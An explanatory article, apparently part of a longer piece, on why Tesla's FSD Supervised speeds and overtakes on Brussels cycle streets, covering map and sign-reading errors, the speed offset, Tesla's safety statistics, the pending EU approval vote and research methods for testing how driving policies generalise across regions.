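The car's speed alone doesn't show whether it came from the speed offset or from American driving habits. A 50% offset, which Tesla allowed in Europe at the time, raises the maximum speed to 45 km/h where the limit is 30 km/h. Many American residential streets have a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h), so a policy with American habits might drive at about the same speed. Tesla's training data are not public, so nobody outside the company can check how many of its examples come from streets like those in Brussels.

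The limit on the screen is more informative, because the four explanations predict different things about it.

| Explanation | Limit on the screen | What should bring the speed down |
|---|---|---|
| Unread sign | 30 never appears | A clearer sign |
| Missing or wrong map entry | 30 may appear, then a wrong value replaces it | A corrected map |
| Deliberate speed setting | 30 stays, and the car exceeds it by a set margin | Changing the setting |
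| Imported habit | 30 stays, and the speed depends on the look of the street and the traffic | Local training data or a firm cap |

In many of the Brussels zones, 30 appeared on the screen as the car passed the sign. Autoblog.nl describes the display changing to 50 a few seconds later, with no new sign in view, and the car adjusting its speed to match. An unread sign can't explain those cases, and the signs weren't hard to read, since the conventional sign reader in a Citroën C3 got every one right on the same stretches. The speed offset was set to zero and would not have changed the displayed limit.

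That leaves the map, or some rule that combines the map with the cameras. Tesla uses both to detect speed limits, according to Reuters' *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026), and Tesla advises owners that the system is more accurate with the latest map data. The general limit in Brussels is 30 km/h, with exceptions of 50 or 70 on some major roads, as the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* explains. A map that treated 50 as the general limit would be wrong on most streets. But the software could also show 50 with a correct map, if it assumed that a zone sign stops applying after the next junction and then fell back on 50.

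If the map entry for a street is wrong, every Tesla should make the same error there, from either direction, until Tesla updates the map. If the software instead drops zone limits too early, the error should appear at a similar point after the sign on any street, including streets in other countries.

A learned habit may still play a part. The screen showed the wrong limit on about 26 of the 29 segments, but the car exceeded the actual limit on only 16. On at least ten segments, it stayed at or below 30 km/h while displaying a different limit. Traffic explains some of this, but even on clear stretches the car kept to the limit about 41% of the time. Something else kept its speed down, possibly a learned response to narrow streets and parked cars. If so, the wrong limit allowed the car to go faster than 30 km/h, and the policy chose a speed within that wrong limit based on the driving it had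 learned.

Isolating the habit requires measuring the car's speed while the screen correctly shows 30. If the car stays within the limit, fixing the display fixes the speeding, but if it still drives at 44 km/h, the policy is overriding or ignoring the limit. The Brussels test has only about three segments with a correct display, too few to tell. Tesla could settle the question from its own logs by comparing, at each moment, the limit from the camera, the limit from the map, the limit the software applied, and the speed the policy would have chosen without a limit.

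Overtaking on cycle streets looks more like a habit learned on other roads. Passing a slow cyclist is legal on most roads, so a policy trained on them has many examples of it. The screen is less help here, because even a correct 30 km/h limit does not imply that overtaking is forbidden. A better test would put the car behind a cyclist on a cycle street and on an ordinary street of the same width. If the car tries to pass equally often on both, the cycle-street sign has no effect on it. The test would not show whether the car fails to recognise the sign or has nothing in its training that connects the sign to overtaking.

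Tesla's policy could have learned to give way to people on crossings from driving in California, since drivers are supposed to do so there as well as in Brussels. The test can't show whether the policy has learned a general norm of care or many separate habits that happen to be right in both places.

### What the approvals rested on

RDW says it examined the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW's own tests comprised more than 1,000 runs, and it compared European driving with FSD to driving in recent Teslas without it. Belgium then required another 5,000 km of testing on its own roads. *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that those drives were meant to cover bicycle streets and supplementary signs. Only weeks later, Johanna.be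 found failures with both bicycle streets and speed limits in about 400 km of driving, so either the longer test missed them or the authorities thought supervision was enough.

The Flemish transport ministry's reply suggests the second. Its spokesman, Xavier Lesenne, told Reuters that the driver remains fully responsible and that FSD is a learning system that adapts over time (*Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds*, 2026). But supervision works less well when the display is wrong. The report compares the display to "a passenger constantly reassuring the driver that the speed limit is 50kmh". More training would also not help if the cause is a map entry.

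Tesla uses collision data as part of its safety case in Europe. On its *Article 39* dashboard, named after the EU provision that allows exemptions for new technology, the company claims that its software is at least as safe as manual driving, based on fleet data and fixed-route tests in six European cities. Live in the Future, a small website, breaks down Tesla's Dutch figures by road type.

| | FSD: distance | FSD: collisions | Manual: distance | Manual: collisions |
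|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 16.6 million km | 0 | 158.7 million km | 33 |
| Other roads | 7.0 million km | 3 | 152.9 million km | 109 |

Overall, collisions per kilometre were about 3.5 times rarer with FSD. But 70% of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with 51% of the manual distance, and highways have fewer collisions per kilometre. At the manual rate for each type of road, FSD would have had between eight and nine collisions instead of three, so adjusting for road type reduces the ratio to about 2.8. Away from highways, FSD would have had about five collisions at the manual rate. Even if FSD were no safer than the drivers there, three or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

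Tesla itself cautions that drivers choose when to switch the system on. If they choose easy conditions, the comparison favours FSD even on the same type of road. New Mobility News reports that Tesla also presented slides in Europe that used American data to claim that FSD travels more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* described it as misleading marketing. One problem is that Tesla compared its relatively new cars with the average American car, which is much older.

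The Belgian findings would hold even if the Dutch collision data were right, because the two measure different things. At the collision rate for manual driving on ordinary roads, a 400 km test would produce an average of 0.0003 collisions, so it can't measure crash risk. The Dutch figure of three collisions in seven million kilometres doesn't measure how often the car passes a school at 44 km/h.

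Tesla also released a study in September which found that its cars do not speed excessively with FSD and match the speed of surrounding traffic. This could be consistent with the Belgian test, because a car that matches local drivers will exceed 30 km/h if they do. Measuring other cars on the same 29 segments would show whether FSD drove faster than other traffic or at the same speed.

### The speed offset and the European vote

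The political argument has mostly concerned a different problem, the speeding that Tesla deliberately allows through its settings. In Europe, Tesla replaced the American driving profiles with the speed offset and contextual max speed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based safety organisation, called on EU countries to reject both functions, but not the rest of FSD, in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

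Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* reports ETSC's objections to the speed offset and contextual max speed. The offset let drivers set a maximum up to 50% above the detected limit. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, does not allow a system to offer a default offset above the limit, and ETSC argues that the Dutch exemption never covered this function. ETSC's objection to contextual max speed is narrower. It accepts that a car can use road layout and markings to help work out the limit, but not the speed of other vehicles, because their drivers may be speeding. A car that follows speeding drivers adopts a local convention as it drives, without any training.

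In a letter of 30 April, Sweden's transport administration had similarly asked for the offset's removal and recommended a vote against approval if it remained. Officials in Estonia and Denmark gave more weight to the driver's responsibility.

Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum offset from 50% to 10% on 3 November. In a 30 km/h zone, this lowers the highest permitted setting from 45 to 33 km/h if the car has the right limit. The change addresses the deliberate speeding but not the Belgian fault, because a car that has settled on a limit of 50 km/h is still allowed to drive at 55 km/h on the same street.

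Approval across the EU requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Their technical committee discussed the system on 30 June and 6 October without voting. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) reports that the agenda for 15 December is the first to include a possible vote, under the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. The twelve EU countries that already allow it have 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany would bring this to 47.1%. Adding France as well would bring it to 62.4%, still one country and 2.6 percentage points short. Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026) cites Electrek's reporting that Germany obtained the new name and the smaller offset in return for its support.

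A rejection would affect current owners. The Danish road authority told Reuters that the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and that the countries that relied on it would have to withdraw their own approvals.

### Telling the policy where it is

If local conventions cause conflicting demonstrations, engineers can treat the place as they treat the destination and make it an input. *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, a 2023 paper by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, does this with a single network called AnyD. The policy receives the camera image, a navigation command and the car's region. An attention layer uses the region to decide how strongly each feature of the image should influence the plan. In simplified form,

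$$h'_j=g_j(r)\,h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the $j$-th feature, $r$ is the region and $g_j(r)$ is a learned weight. Regions with similar driving can end up with similar weights, so they share what they have in common, while a place where people drive on the left can have very different ones. The training objective also includes a contrastive term, which is meant to cope with having far more data from some places than from others.

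The benefit depends on how much of the disagreement between drivers comes from the place. For a given scene $o$, the variation in what drivers do splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid o,r)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid o,r]\big)$$

The first part is disagreement within regions, and the second is the difference between regional averages. Suppose half the recordings of a certain kind of street come from a region where people average 40 km/h and half from one where they average 30, with a standard deviation of 3 km/h in each. A policy that doesn't receive the region as an input learns 35 km/h, which is wrong in both. The total variance is 34, of which the region accounts for 25. Adding the region as an input therefore removes nearly three quarters of the disagreement and leaves the part due to individual drivers.

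Zhu and colleagues report that AnyD outperformed conditional imitation baselines, the kind of policy that Codevilla and colleagues introduced, by more than 14% on recordings and by 30% in closed-loop tests in CARLA. This is good evidence that one network can learn several local ways of driving, but the averages don't show whether it follows any particular local rule.

A region input also doesn't help in a place missing from the training data, because the network has learned no weights for it. An engineer could reuse the weights of a similar region, but would have to decide which region resembles Brussels. A label such as "Belgium" might be too coarse, since the 30 km/h rule is specific to the Brussels region. With a region input, the policy also learns to drive like local people, including any who ignore the limit.

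### How much local driving a move requires

Wayve, a London company that trains its driving policy on recordings, reported in 2025 that about 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, had brought a system developed mainly in Britain to roughly its British level of performance. At an average of 40 km/h, 500 hours is 20,000 km, which a small fleet can cover in two months.

Wayve calculated the figure using its own measure of performance, so it is hard to compare with anyone else's. It still suggests that much of what a policy learns in one country is useful in another. Lanes, junctions and pedestrians are similar enough across countries, and 500 hours provide constant practice at keeping to the right.

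Collecting data at random is a poor way to teach a policy rare local rules. If cycle streets make up 0.5% of local driving, 500 hours of data include two and a half hours on them, and a cyclist will be in front of the car for only part of that time. A policy could reach its old average performance while still getting such a rule wrong every time. Engineers would do better to list the rules that differ and collect data on the streets where they apply.

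Tesla's experience in Australia suggests the same thing. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) used FSD there for 100 days and had to intervene more than 90% of the time at speed limits that apply only at certain hours, such as in school zones. In one case the car slowed for a school zone in the evening, long after the limit had ended. Local drivers wouldn't do that, so it is unlikely to be a copied habit. The car apparently detected the limit but didn't take its hours into account.

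Good performance in one place may also reflect special preparation, which would make it weak evidence of how the software will drive in another city. Four former Tesla employees told Reuters that before public demonstrations, staff had spent long hours mapping routes and training the software on specific hazards. They considered this work impossible to repeat on a broad scale.

### Holding out drivers, cities and rules

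A policy that has learned general norms of driving should lose little when it meets people and places it has never seen. One that has learned local habits should lose a lot. To measure this, researchers can remove a whole group $k$ from the training data, test the policy on that group, and compare it with a policy that did train on it:

$$G_k=L(k\mid k\ \text{held out})-L(k\mid k\ \text{included})$$

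Here $L$ is a measure of bad driving on group $k$, such as violations per 100 km. Both policies should be trained on the same amount of data and tested on recordings or roads that neither has seen. The second term is necessary because some cities are harder to drive in than others. Repeating the comparison for three kinds of group shows where the policy stops generalizing.

| What researchers hold out | What is new to the policy | What a large $G$ would suggest |
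|---|---|---|
| Whole drivers, on familiar roads | The person | The policy has copied individuals |
| Whole cities, under familiar rules | The streets and local habits as well | It depends on local layouts or customs |
| Whole rule systems | The law as well | It has learned local rules as if they applied everywhere |

If the loss is small for new drivers and cities but much larger for new rule systems, the policy generalizes within one legal system but not to others. Testing on randomly chosen clips can't show this, because clips from the same driver or street appear in both the training and test sets.

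The simulated towns of Codevilla, Müller and colleagues come close to the middle row. Their best policy's completion rate fell by 24 percentage points in a new town with the same rules. They didn't train a policy on the second town for comparison, so some of the drop may have occurred because that town was harder. But the policies without turn commands did slightly better in the second town, which makes this less likely. Unfamiliar streets probably caused much of the drop, with no change in the law or in how people drive.

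The choice of $L$ matters as much as the choice of group. Distance from local drivers' paths measures how closely a policy follows their habits, while violations of local law measure how well it follows the rules. Improving one can worsen the other. If drivers in a Brussels 30 km/h zone typically do 44 km/h, a policy that also does 44 matches their typical speed but breaks the speed limit. A useful test would report both measures, along with collisions.

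The bottom row is the hardest to fill because public datasets cover few legal systems. Researchers could train on the American recordings in nuPlan and hold out the Singapore ones, but that would test only one new set of rules, and the switch to driving on the left would dominate the result. They could then give the policy the new rule as an input, such as a signal that overtaking is forbidden on this street. A policy that obeys the signal immediately can apply a rule it has no examples of, while one that first needs hundreds of recordings has to learn each local rule separately.

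People outside Tesla could run a rougher version on public roads by repeating Johanna.be's protocol with the same software in several of the twelve countries that allow the system. If the car stops applying the 30 km/h limit after the sign in every country tested, the cause is probably how the software handles zones, whereas a failure only in Brussels would more likely come from the map.
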